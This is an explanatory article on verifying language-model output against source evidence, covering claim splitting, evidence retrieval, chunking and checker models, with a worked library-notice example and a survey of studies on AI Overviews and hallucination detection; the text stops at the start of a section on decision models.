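# Checking AI-generated text against evidence after it is written

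## What a check against evidence establishes

Many information systems answer questions or summarise documents with a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such a system usually gives the model documents to work from, and most of the time the model's text follows them. Sometimes the text adds a detail that is in none of the documents, or changes one that is. One safeguard is to pass the finished text and the documents to a second model, which marks anything in the text that the documents do not support. The model that writes the text is called the generator, the model that compares it with the documents is the checker, and the documents are the evidence.

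### How unsupported text gets into an answer

A generator writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and appends it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search runs first, and the passages it finds are added to the generator's input with the user's question. Those passages make words that agree with them more probable, but they don't rule out other words. Patterns from training still affect every prediction, so the most likely continuation can be a sentence with no counterpart in the passages. MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Google also tells publishers that these models predict probable words and do not look facts up.

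*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's description of how it produces AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of many search pages. The system gives the model snippets from the ranked search results, and the model may run further searches on parts of the question. It then writes a response from what it has found and adds links to pages that support the response.

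The links come last in that description, so a link might not lead to the page that a sentence came from. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit of Overviews on health questions, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) suggest that the system may write an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, and that the model may rely more on its training than on the retrieved pages. Their data cannot separate these explanations. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

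### Claims and support

Suppose a council publishes this notice (it is invented, as is the summary below it):

> The Mill Road library will close for repairs on 3 March and is expected to reopen in June. Loans due during the closure are extended to 30 June. The repairs cost £240,000, of which the county pays half.

A generator produces a summary with four claims:

1. The library closes on 3 March for repairs.
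2. It will reopen in June.
3. The county is paying £120,000.
4. Borrowers will not be charged late fees.

A claim is a sentence or part of one in the output that someone can check on its own. It is supported if the evidence states it or implies it. Otherwise it is unsupported, whether the evidence contradicts it or leaves it open. One way to test a claim is to ask whether a reader who accepts every word of the notice, and knows nothing else about the library, would have to accept the claim.

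Claim 1 is clearly supported. The figure in claim 3 is not in the notice, but half of £240,000 is £120,000, so the claim follows and is supported. A checker that only looked for matching numbers would get it wrong. Claim 4 is unsupported because the notice doesn't mention fees. A council might well do what the claim describes, and the extension to 30 June makes it more plausible, but someone whose book was already overdue in February, or who keeps one until August, might still have to pay.

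Claim 2 is unsupported on a strict reading, because "is expected to reopen" in the notice became "will reopen" in the summary. The notice would still be accurate if the building work overran into September. Many people would accept the claim anyway, and the difference hardly matters to a casual reader, though it matters a lot to someone booking the library's hall for a June wedding. Half of this summary is unsupported on the strict reading and a quarter on the lenient one. Anyone who builds a check has to settle this kind of question before any error rate means much.

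### Support and truth

None of these definitions depends on whether a claim is true. If the council does waive all late fees this spring, claim 4 is true but still unsupported, and claim 1 is supported even if it is false because the notice has the wrong closing date.

ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes a case of text that was supported but false. Reporters looking into a Texas businessman found the website of a company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The site described more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of storage across six hubs. The company legally exists, but the rest appears to be fiction. Its phone numbers were dead, and the domain traced back to a firm that sells a $2.99-a-month AI website builder. When one of the reporters searched for an award listed on the site, the AI Overview named the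 company among recent winners. A checker with that website as its evidence would have been correct to mark the claim as supported.

The opposite mismatch, a claim that is true but unsupported, is common. At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches built on SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. The results appear in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article. Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Those are fair complaints about the accuracy figures, but they affect the comparison between the two months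 less, because both used the same questions.

A flag is a checker's verdict that a claim is unsupported. If the verdict is right, the evidence used in the check does not contain or imply the claim. The claim may still be true, so the flag is a reason to investigate further. If the checker is right not to flag a claim, the evidence supports it, but that support is only as reliable as the evidence. Checkers sometimes flag supported claims and miss unsupported ones.

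### The steps of the safeguard

A full check runs in this order:

1. Generate: the generator writes the answer or summary.
2. Split: the system breaks the text into claims.
3. Find evidence: for each claim, it picks out the passages that bear on it.
4. Judge: the checker compares claim and passages and returns a verdict.
5. Score: the system turns the checker's output into a number for each claim, sentence or phrase.
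6. Act: it keeps, removes or rewrites flagged claims, or sends them to a person.
7. Display: readers see the text, perhaps with warnings or scores.
8. Monitor: the operator keeps testing the whole chain as models, documents and questions change.

Most research attention goes to the judging step, and some models are built for it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one of them, MiniCheck, as checking generated claims against a grounding document. But the judging step doesn't catch mistakes made in earlier steps. If the splitter drops claim 4 from the library summary, for example, the checker never receives that claim and can't flag it.

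### How often a deployed product goes beyond its sources

The best measure of the need comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they sent Google 55,393 trending queries in 19 subject categories, all from one location in the United States. An Overview appeared for 7,583 of them. The researchers downloaded the pages that each Overview cited, then used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, first to split the Overviews into claims and then to compare each claim with the full text of every page its Overview cited. That gave 98,020 verdicts across 7,491 Overviews:

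| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms or by inference | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |

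Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, which makes 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The average Overview held about 13 claims, so the errors spread widely: only 41.9% of Overviews had every claim supported. Most of the failures resemble claim 4 in the library summary, a statement that the sources simply lack. (Claim 3 would probably count as Vague. Claim 2 has no obvious home among the five labels, since it is more definite than its source, not less.)

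To check the verdicts behind the 11% figure, two annotators re-labelled 100 of them, 20 from each label, and agreed with the model on 98. The step that split Overviews into claims was less reliable. In a sample of 100 Overviews, it missed about one fact in six, and nobody knows how well supported those facts were. The 11% may also be too high, for two reasons. First, the researchers did not read cited pages on Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages in fact supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Second, the Overviews took temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the crawler reached the cited pages. Fewer than half the claims in the Climate category counted as supported, though many were probably correct when a user would have read them. A live system should therefore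 save the evidence when it generates the text.

In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Yet health was the best category for Xu and colleagues, at 94.8% supported. The two studies tested the same product half a year apart, so the gap between their results needs explaining.

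The results differ partly because the questions did. The health audit by Agnoli and colleagues used long, detailed questions, averaging 44 words, while the earlier study by Xu and colleagues used trending searches and included only 74 Overviews on health. The checkers also differed. The health audit used HallOumi, an openly available classifier that was stricter than the audit's human coders, though the 56.7% already corrects for that. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it, whereas the health audit compared each statement with the pages attached to it, which is a harder test to pass. One in nine is therefore a figure for popular queries under a fairly generous rule, and it should not be applied to other products or other kinds of question.

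### Why check after generation, and what the check cannot see

An operator who wants fewer unsupported claims would naturally start upstream, by telling the generator to use only the passages provided, improving the search, or training the model to stay closer to its sources. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on training models to make fewer such errors, lists verifying responses, retrieval, training and changing how the model picks its words as separate lines of work on one problem. Google relied on upstream measures when early Overviews went wrong. The fixes Google (2024) announced included better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire and user-generated content, which affect whether an Overview appears and what goes into it.

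Measures like these make unsupported claims less likely, but they don't show whether a particular answer contains one. Good sources don't settle that either, since Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited pages and the fidelity of the claims were largely independent. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly notes that subtle factual errors can survive even when the correct evidence is in the generator's input. In an example from the Miami Herald article, the Overview was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the right website, which listed Ma among its inductees, but stated that there was no record of the induction. Retrieval had found the right page, and comparing the sentence with that page would have exposed the error.

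An operator can look for errors without evidence, for instance by sampling several answers to the same question and seeing whether they agree. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and *CalibraRL* notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. Retrieval allows a better check, because the operator can compare the answer with the retrieved documents. A separate checker also works with a generator that the operator cannot retrain, and the operator can test the checker independently of the generator.

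However good a checker becomes, it cannot detect that a source is fake or out of date unless other evidence reveals it. It also cannot use a document it was never given. If it were given the council's policy on fees along with the library notice, claim 4 might become supported or contradicted.

Checking claims against evidence also does not detect omissions. A summary of the notice that consisted only of "The repairs cost £240,000" would pass the check but be useless to anyone with a book to return. The four-claim summary also leaves out 30 June, the one date that borrowers need, and checking its claims would not reveal that. In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and 89% of the accuracy points lost were for omitted content. That may partly explain why they found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported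 an Overview and how accurate it was (a rank correlation of 0.01). Noise in the automated checking probably weakened the correlation too. But Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness (40.4%) as those with citations (39.2%).

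## Splitting the text into claims and finding the evidence

Before a checker can run, the system has to determine how much of the output counts as one claim and which text to compare each claim with. Either choice can change the verdict on the same output.

### Sentences, atomic facts and spans

The library summary, written as running text, might read: "The Mill Road library closes on 3 March for repairs, and it will reopen in June. The county is paying £120,000, and borrowers will not be charged late fees."

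The simplest unit is the sentence. Software can find sentence boundaries easily, and the wording stays intact. But each of these sentences joins a supported claim to an unsupported one. On the strict reading, a checker should flag both sentences, and the reader then can't tell that the closing date and the county's share are supported. A checker can also miss errors. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting claims, warns that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction in the third.

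Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore scored text by atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and many later methods build on theirs. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted a list of atomic facts from each biography, and annotators revised the list. Other annotators then removed irrelevant facts and looked up the rest in Wikipedia. A biography's FActScore is the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts, and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

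The score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but the library summary doesn't, because a borrower cares more about late fees than about who pays for the roof.

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, but a close overall score is little evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, yet its overall scores were less accurate for two of the three systems, because most of its mistakes ran in the same direction while the smaller model's largely cancelled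 out.

Here is the library summary as atomic facts:

1. The library closes on 3 March.
2. The closure is for repairs.
3. The library will reopen in June.
4. The county is paying £120,000.
5. Borrowers will not be charged late fees.

Facts 3 and 5 are unsupported on the strict reading, so the error rate is two in five. With the earlier list of four claims, the rate for the same summary was two in four. A splitter could lower it further by adding "Mill Road has a library". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows that splitting a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can eventually yield "California exists", and finds no clear point at which to stop. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those.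 Error rates from two splitters are therefore not comparable.

A third option is to mark the faulty words, or span, inside the text. In the library summary, those would be "will" in "will reopen" and the whole clause about late fees. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) comes close to this by separating a core statement from its qualifiers. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the core is the population figure, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. The checker identifies the part that fails, so a wrong year doesn't cause the figure to be marked wrong. On the FActScore biographies, with the largest Qwen3.5 model, these scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.092 when the same method scored each claim whole. Marking spans works less well when the error is in how words relate. If a summary said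 the library was reopening on 3 March and closing in June, it would be hard to say which word was wrong.

### Making each claim stand alone

Out of context, "it will reopen in June" leaves out what will reopen, and "the county is paying £120,000" leaves out what the money is for. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) is typical of current practice. A language model splits each sentence into claims, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores relations of time, cause and comparison that the sentence left out, adds background that the claim presupposes, and checks that the claim is concrete enough to verify.

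Removing context from a claim can cause a false alarm. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supported government regulation. A splitter reduces it to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search then finds evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker flags the original sentence even though it was accurate.

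Splitting a text into claims can hide an error when a claim no longer identifies the person it is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the splitter only replaces "she" with "Ann Jansson", a page about another Ann Jansson can seem to confirm the claim, so the splitter also has to add "the Swedish footballer".

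Adding too much detail to a claim can make a checker flag it for something that wasn't in the original text. If the splitter writes "The Mill Road library, which the county runs, closes on 3 March", a checker should flag the claim because the notice doesn't mention who runs the library, but the summary didn't mention it either. Gunjal and Durrett tested for this problem on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, using artificial evidence that supported a fact but left out a neighbouring one. A simple rewriting prompt turned 13.4% of the claims from supported to unsupported, and a more restrictive prompt turned 3.9%. After reviewing those cases by hand, they estimated that the problem actually affected about 6% of claims on average. They advise adding just enough to identify the subject and preferring details that most documents would mention, such as "rugby player" rather than "former player for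 North Queensland Cowboys".

A splitter can also correct the text by accident. If it changed "will reopen in June" to "is expected to reopen in June", the checker would pass the claim while readers still saw "will". To prevent this, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) copies claims word for word, but this leaves pronouns unresolved. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, adds inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". When a claim is flagged, reviewers can then see whether the generator or the splitter supplied the wrong words.

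### Setting aside what cannot be checked

Suppose the summary had also called the library "a treasured part of the neighbourhood". No council notice could confirm or refute that, and a checker would probably flag it. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every statement as verifiable can penalise a text unfairly. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia.

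Before splitting a sentence into claims, Claimify uses a language model to check whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and to remove whatever isn't. It then looks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. If the surrounding text doesn't show which meaning is intended, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly lets the model mark a sentence as having no verifiable claim or as unable to stand alone.

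This is sensible, but a sentence may then have no flag either because the checker found support for it or because it was never checked. A system should record these two outcomes separately, because filters make mistakes. For example, "Borrowers can relax about late fees" looks like a friendly remark, but it is much the same promise as claim 4.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Splitting shows where an error is, but the evidence that it makes verdicts more accurate is weak. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested splitting on a benchmark of ten datasets, counting a claim as supported only if every atomic fact in it was supported. GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while that of their own best checker fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four.

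Splitting short claims still didn't help a newer model in the *TriQua* experiments. The largest Qwen3.5 model did best when it judged each claim whole against supplied evidence, with an F1 score (which combines the precision and completeness of its verdicts) of 86.2. Splitting with TriQua gave 85.9, and two older splitters gave 83.6 and 81.1. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger attribute the gap mainly to the strict rule that a claim fails if any of its pieces fails, since each extra piece adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a supported claim.

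Splitting seems to help when each piece gets its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports a gain of 0.06 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on one dataset under that condition, and almost no change when every piece reused the evidence for the whole claim. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), however, splitting numerical claims into yes/no questions lowered accuracy because some of the questions drifted from the main point. The system in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) retrieves evidence for parts of a claim but scores that evidence against the full claim. For a short answer with its evidence at hand, a builder can reasonably skip the split unless someone needs to know which part failed.

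Splitting the reference text instead reveals omissions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave models reference answers and candidate answers, and half of the candidates were incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 77.8% of the candidates correctly when it split the candidate, 85% when it split neither, and 97.5% when it split the reference and looked for each piece in the candidate. In the library notice example, this method would expose the missing 30 June deadline. It would also report every other detail the summary left out, even though a summary has to leave things out. Zhang's labels counted any missing content as a fault, so an operator would first have to decide which omissions matter.

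### Where the evidence comes from

| Evidence | What the check can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed source document, as in summarisation | Anything the summary adds or changes | Errors in the source, or whether an addition is true |
| The passages retrieved for the generator | Whether the answer kept to those passages | Relevant documents that the search missed |
| Passages from a fresh search | Support or contradiction from elsewhere | Whether the answer kept to its original sources |

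A check that reuses the retrieved passages carries over any mistakes in the search. If the search missed the council's fees policy, the check should flag a promise of no late fees as unsupported, even if the policy would have confirmed it. If the search found a notice from an earlier closure and the answer repeats the old dates from that notice, the check passes them.

A fresh search could find the policy and settle the question. It could also return a page about a Mill Road library in another town, so this is where claims most need to make sense on their own. Splitting matters more here too, because a system may need atomic facts to find the right documents even if it doesn't need them to judge the claim, as Tang and colleagues note. Search results can also be wrong or planted, a problem covered in the section on why checkers fail.

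### Cutting long documents into chunks

Many specialised checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time, so they cut a document into chunks. MiniCheck's are about 400 to 500 tokens long. The usual rule is to compare the claim with every chunk and keep the highest score:

support(claim) = max over all chunks of score(chunk, claim)

Taking the maximum makes sense when one passage is enough to support a claim, since the rest of a long report shouldn't count against it. It fails when the support is spread across several passages. In one of the synthetic documents that Tang and colleagues used for training, one sentence states that renovations doubled the capacity of the Tijuana Stadium, and the next states that it previously held 1,500 people. Together they support the claim that it holds 3,000. If a chunk boundary falls between them, neither chunk supports the claim on its own, and even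 a good checker will wrongly flag it as unsupported. Splitting the claim doesn't help, because "the stadium holds 3,000" is already a single fact, whereas a checker can split "the library closes on 3 March and the county is paying £120,000" and match each half to a different chunk.

Taking the maximum can also hide errors. If page 1 of a notice gives 3 March and page 9 moves the date to 10 March, a claim that gives the old date will still pass because page 1 supports it. Long documents also give more chances for a mistaken match. If a checker wrongly accepted an unsupported claim on 1% of chunks, independently each time, it would accept the claim somewhere in a 50-chunk document about 39% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the risk still grows with length.

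Overlapping chunks reduce the loss of context where the text is cut. Giving the checker several of the best chunks together also lets it combine facts and notice conflicts, if the search has selected the right ones. Xu and colleagues avoided the selection step by giving their model whole pages.

### How much the method and the evidence matter

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, ran four checking methods on the same texts. They took human-written summaries from five datasets and had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, summarise the same documents. The methods differ at almost every step:

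| Method | Splitting and filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | A chosen knowledge source |
| SAFE | Atomic facts, rewritten to stand alone; drops irrelevant ones | Up to five rounds of Google search per fact |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only; drops opinions, metaphors and hypotheticals | The top five Google results per claim |
| FaStFact | Atomic claims | Full web pages, but only for claims the model is not already sure of |

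The FaStFact shortcut saves money, but when the model is confident about a claim, it judges the claim from memory, without retrieved evidence.

To compare the four methods, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in each one to split the text into claims and judge them, and added the original document to the web evidence. Human summaries scored higher than the models' under every method, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, but no model beat all the others under all four. The methods probably agree partly because they used the same model and source document, so their results might differ more in their original forms.

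With the web search switched off and everything else kept the same, the human summaries stayed about 0.06 ahead of the models' average on four datasets. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, their score fell to 0.689, below all five models (0.724 to 0.752). People who explain science to lay readers add background that the paper doesn't contain, and a check against the paper alone counts that background as unsupported. The human score recovered when the web search was switched back on.

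Changing the evidence reversed a result that had held under all four methods. Both versions of the check are valid, but they suit different uses. Someone who wants to know what a contract commits them to needs the source-only check, because a true statement about contracts in general could still mislead them about this one. A science magazine would get many useless flags from the source-only check.

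### Whether several sources corroborate one another

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that checks news summaries against several sources, in case one is wrong or incomplete. The design follows the journalist's habit of seeking a second source. One model, Qwen-Plus, extracts up to ten claims from a summary, with no separate step for resolving pronouns. For each claim, the system gathers the first 2,000 characters of the original article, the introductions of three Wikipedia articles and five web search snippets, and joins them into one text. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read this text and each rate the claim from 0 (the evidence fully supports it) to 1 (the evidence fully contradicts it). If the average exceeds 0.5, Qwen-Plus makes a minimal correction, and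 the process repeats up to three times.

Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 summaries, 57 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. A language model scored the summaries for factuality on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average was 81 before correction and 82 after. The system did not make the 43 faithful summaries worse, but it raised the average for the faulty ones only from 67 to 69, so most of the errors must have remained. With a Llama model in place of Qwen-Plus, the system made no edits.

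Three human raters were more positive, scoring the factual reliability of 50 summaries at 3.72 out of 5 before correction and 4.08 after. That gain is hard to reconcile with a system that left most summaries unchanged. If it had edited one in ten, the edited summaries would have had to improve by an average of 3.6 points.

The scoring may explain part of the weak result. If the evidence never mentions a claim, it neither supports nor contradicts it, so the claim could easily score near 0.5 and go unflagged. Claim 4 in the library summary might pass for that reason. Cutting the article at 2,000 characters also removes the best evidence for anything reported after that point.

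Xie and Ni suggest that agreement across sources is a useful signal of reliability, but their design can't show this. Each model gave one verdict on the combined text from the article, Wikipedia and the web, so there are no separate verdicts to compare. The three sources also may not be independent. Wikipedia articles often cite news reports, and a web search for a claim from a news story may return the same story or copies of it. If two independent sources each wrongly confirm a claim 10% of the time, both do so 1% of the time. If one copies the other, both do so 10% of the time. The fake energy company in the ProPublica case had its own website and a mention in an AI Overview, but the Overview may have taken its information from that website.

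An operator who wants independent corroboration should get a separate verdict for each source, trace matching pages to their origin, and count all copies of one report as a single source.

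## Choosing the model that does the checking

Several kinds of model can act as the checker, and they differ most in what they return besides a verdict and how much each verdict costs.

Tests of checkers often use two sets of human-labelled examples. RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 answers and summaries from six generators, with unsupported spans marked by annotators. LLM-AggreFact is the ten-dataset benchmark Tang and colleagues built for *MiniCheck*. Researchers often report results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A checker with a high AUROC can still flag far too much or too little, because the AUROC doesn't depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

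### Entailment models

An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another. Its input is the evidence (the premise) and the claim (the hypothesis), joined into one sequence. A neural network processes the sequence, and its final layer outputs three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For claim 4 in the library summary, about late fees, a good model would put most of the probability on "leaves it open". If the summary had given the closing date as 4 March, most would go to "contradicts". A checker that only needs to separate supported from unsupported claims adds the probabilities of "contradicts" and "leaves it open" to get the probability that a claim is unsupported.

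Most of these models are small and cheap to run. AlignScore, which has 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 4.7 million examples, can check the 13,000 test claims in LLM-AggreFact for about $0.20. Its balanced accuracy on those claims was 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million entailment examples scored 61.0% and cost $7.39 to run.

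Tang and colleagues blame the training data. Public entailment datasets lack examples as complex as those a checker handles in practice, where a sentence may contain several facts and the support for one fact may be spread over several sentences of the evidence.

### Small models trained for checking

MiniCheck was an attempt to supply the missing examples. Real errors are expensive to label, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 construct artificial ones by two methods. The first starts from a claim and builds documents around it. Applied to the library, it would go like this:

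1. Take a claim that a person wrote, such as "The library closes on 3 March and the county is paying £120,000", and split it into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, write two sentences that support it only in combination. For the county's share, these could be "The repairs cost £240,000" and "The county pays half".
3. Write a document that includes all these sentences but never states the conclusion. The document and the claim form a supported example.
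4. Write a second document that leaves out one sentence, say the cost of the repairs. The county's share no longer follows, so this document and the same claim form an unsupported example. GPT-4 first checks that the remaining information really doesn't imply the fact.
5. Recombine the facts into shorter claims. "The library closes on 3 March" is still supported by the second document, although the full claim isn't.

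The two documents share most of their content, but only one supports the claim. To learn to tell them apart, a model has to combine sentences and check every fact in the claim, because one fact missing from the document changes the claim's label. It can't rely on counting shared words or finding the single sentence that best matches the claim.

Documents made this way are somewhat unnatural, so the second method starts from text that people wrote. It cuts a document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each in one sentence. The method then deletes sentences from a chunk one at a time, and GPT-4 judges after each deletion which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also pairs each summary with the other two chunks, which may repeat some of the same information in different words.

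The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset and trained a 770-million-parameter model on all 35,000. The model scores a claim against a document from 0 to 1, and a claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. On LLM-AggreFact, its balanced accuracy was about four points above AlignScore's and within one point of GPT-4's, and checking the test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Prices have changed since 2024 and judges have improved, but the result showed that suitable training data could make up for a very large difference in model size.

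MiniCheck doesn't explain its score or show which words are wrong. It also checks each sentence without the ones before it, which is why pipelines often rewrite claims to stand alone. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ContextCheck*, avoid this rewriting by also giving the checker the earlier sentences of the answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 96,000 examples, in one version that outputs only a label and another that first writes out its reasoning. On 14 standard datasets, the gain over earlier checkers of that size was slight, from 72.8 to 73.5 in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. On three datasets of sentences that depend on context, the gain was more than ten points. For two of those three, however, the test sentences came from the same procedure as some of the training data, and only sentences on which four language models agreed were kept, so the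 gain on ordinary text may be smaller.

Other recent checkers write a report on each error. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to check a text sentence by sentence and return the relevant evidence, the type of error, a justification and a correction. They trained the models to detect several types of error, including forecasts restated as facts, as in claim 2 of the library summary. On six public datasets, the version built on Alibaba's Qwen model had a macro-F1 of 83.7, compared with 81.4 for MiniCheck and 85.9 for GPT-5. The version built on Meta's Llama scored 77.5, so the gap between the two versions was larger than the Qwen version's lead over MiniCheck.

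The same checkers were far better than any judge at naming error types on the benchmark that Bai and colleagues built. The Qwen version reached 92.3% balanced accuracy, against 64.7% for the best judge, GPT-4o. But the pipeline that produced the benchmark's errors had also produced the errors in the training data. When a different language model wrote the test errors, the score fell to 81.5%, still well ahead of the judges. The checkers also needed 34 to 38 seconds per example to write their reports, which is acceptable for reviewing a document overnight but too slow for a chat window.

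In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write a similar report. The training rewarded a well-formed report, a correct verdict, and overlap between the sentences the model marked and the faulty ones. The overlap reward, as they define it, does not penalize marking extra sentences, so anyone adopting this design should test how often the model marks sentences that have no fault.

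### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with the evidence, the claim and an instruction to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The model generates its verdict as text, and software extracts the label. The operator can also ask for a reason, a quotation from the evidence or a correction. If the provider exposes token probabilities, software can read the probability that the next word is "yes" instead of extracting a label, and the operator can use that number to rank claims or set a cutoff.

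A judge's main advantage is that it needs no training, and the operator can change its rules by editing the prompt. If the council wants the strict reading of claim 2, the operator can state in the prompt that an expected event is not a certain one. Whether a small trained checker applies that rule depends on its training data.

Judges are slower and more expensive. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on 2,675 RAGTruth responses for $10.97, or about 0.4 cents each. Across their whole study, a call took 1.6 to 2.6 seconds on average, even without an explanation in the output.

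Adding a worked example to the prompt sounds like an obvious improvement, but its effect is unpredictable. Bai and colleagues tested judges with no example and with one:

| Judge | Own benchmark, no example | Own benchmark, one example | FRANK, no example | FRANK, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.1% | 49.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.6% | 59.2% | 67.0% | 77.1% |
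| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 46.4% | 76.5% | 75.7% |

The figures are balanced accuracies. FRANK is a human-labelled set of summaries. Scores on the other benchmark are low partly because a judge had to name the type of error correctly as well as notice it. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may respond differently, but an example that helps one judge can hurt another, so an operator should test the prompt with and without the example.

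To see what the extra cost buys, suppose the library summary goes to a small trained checker and to an LLM judge. The outputs below are invented, but they have the form that each kind returns:

| Claim | Small trained checker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| The library closes on 3 March for repairs | 0.98 | Supported. The notice gives the date and the reason. |
| It will reopen in June | 0.71 | Unsupported. The notice gives June only as an expectation. |
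| The county is paying £120,000 | 0.64 | Supported. The county pays half of £240,000. |
| Borrowers will not be charged late fees | 0.22 | Unsupported. The notice extends loans but does not mention fees. |

With a threshold of 0.5, the trained checker flags only the fourth claim. It gives the second and third middling scores with no explanation. The judge's reasons show that one involves a change of certainty and the other a sum, so a reviewer can settle both in seconds. But those reasons are also generated text and can be wrong in the same ways as the summary.

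### Decision models

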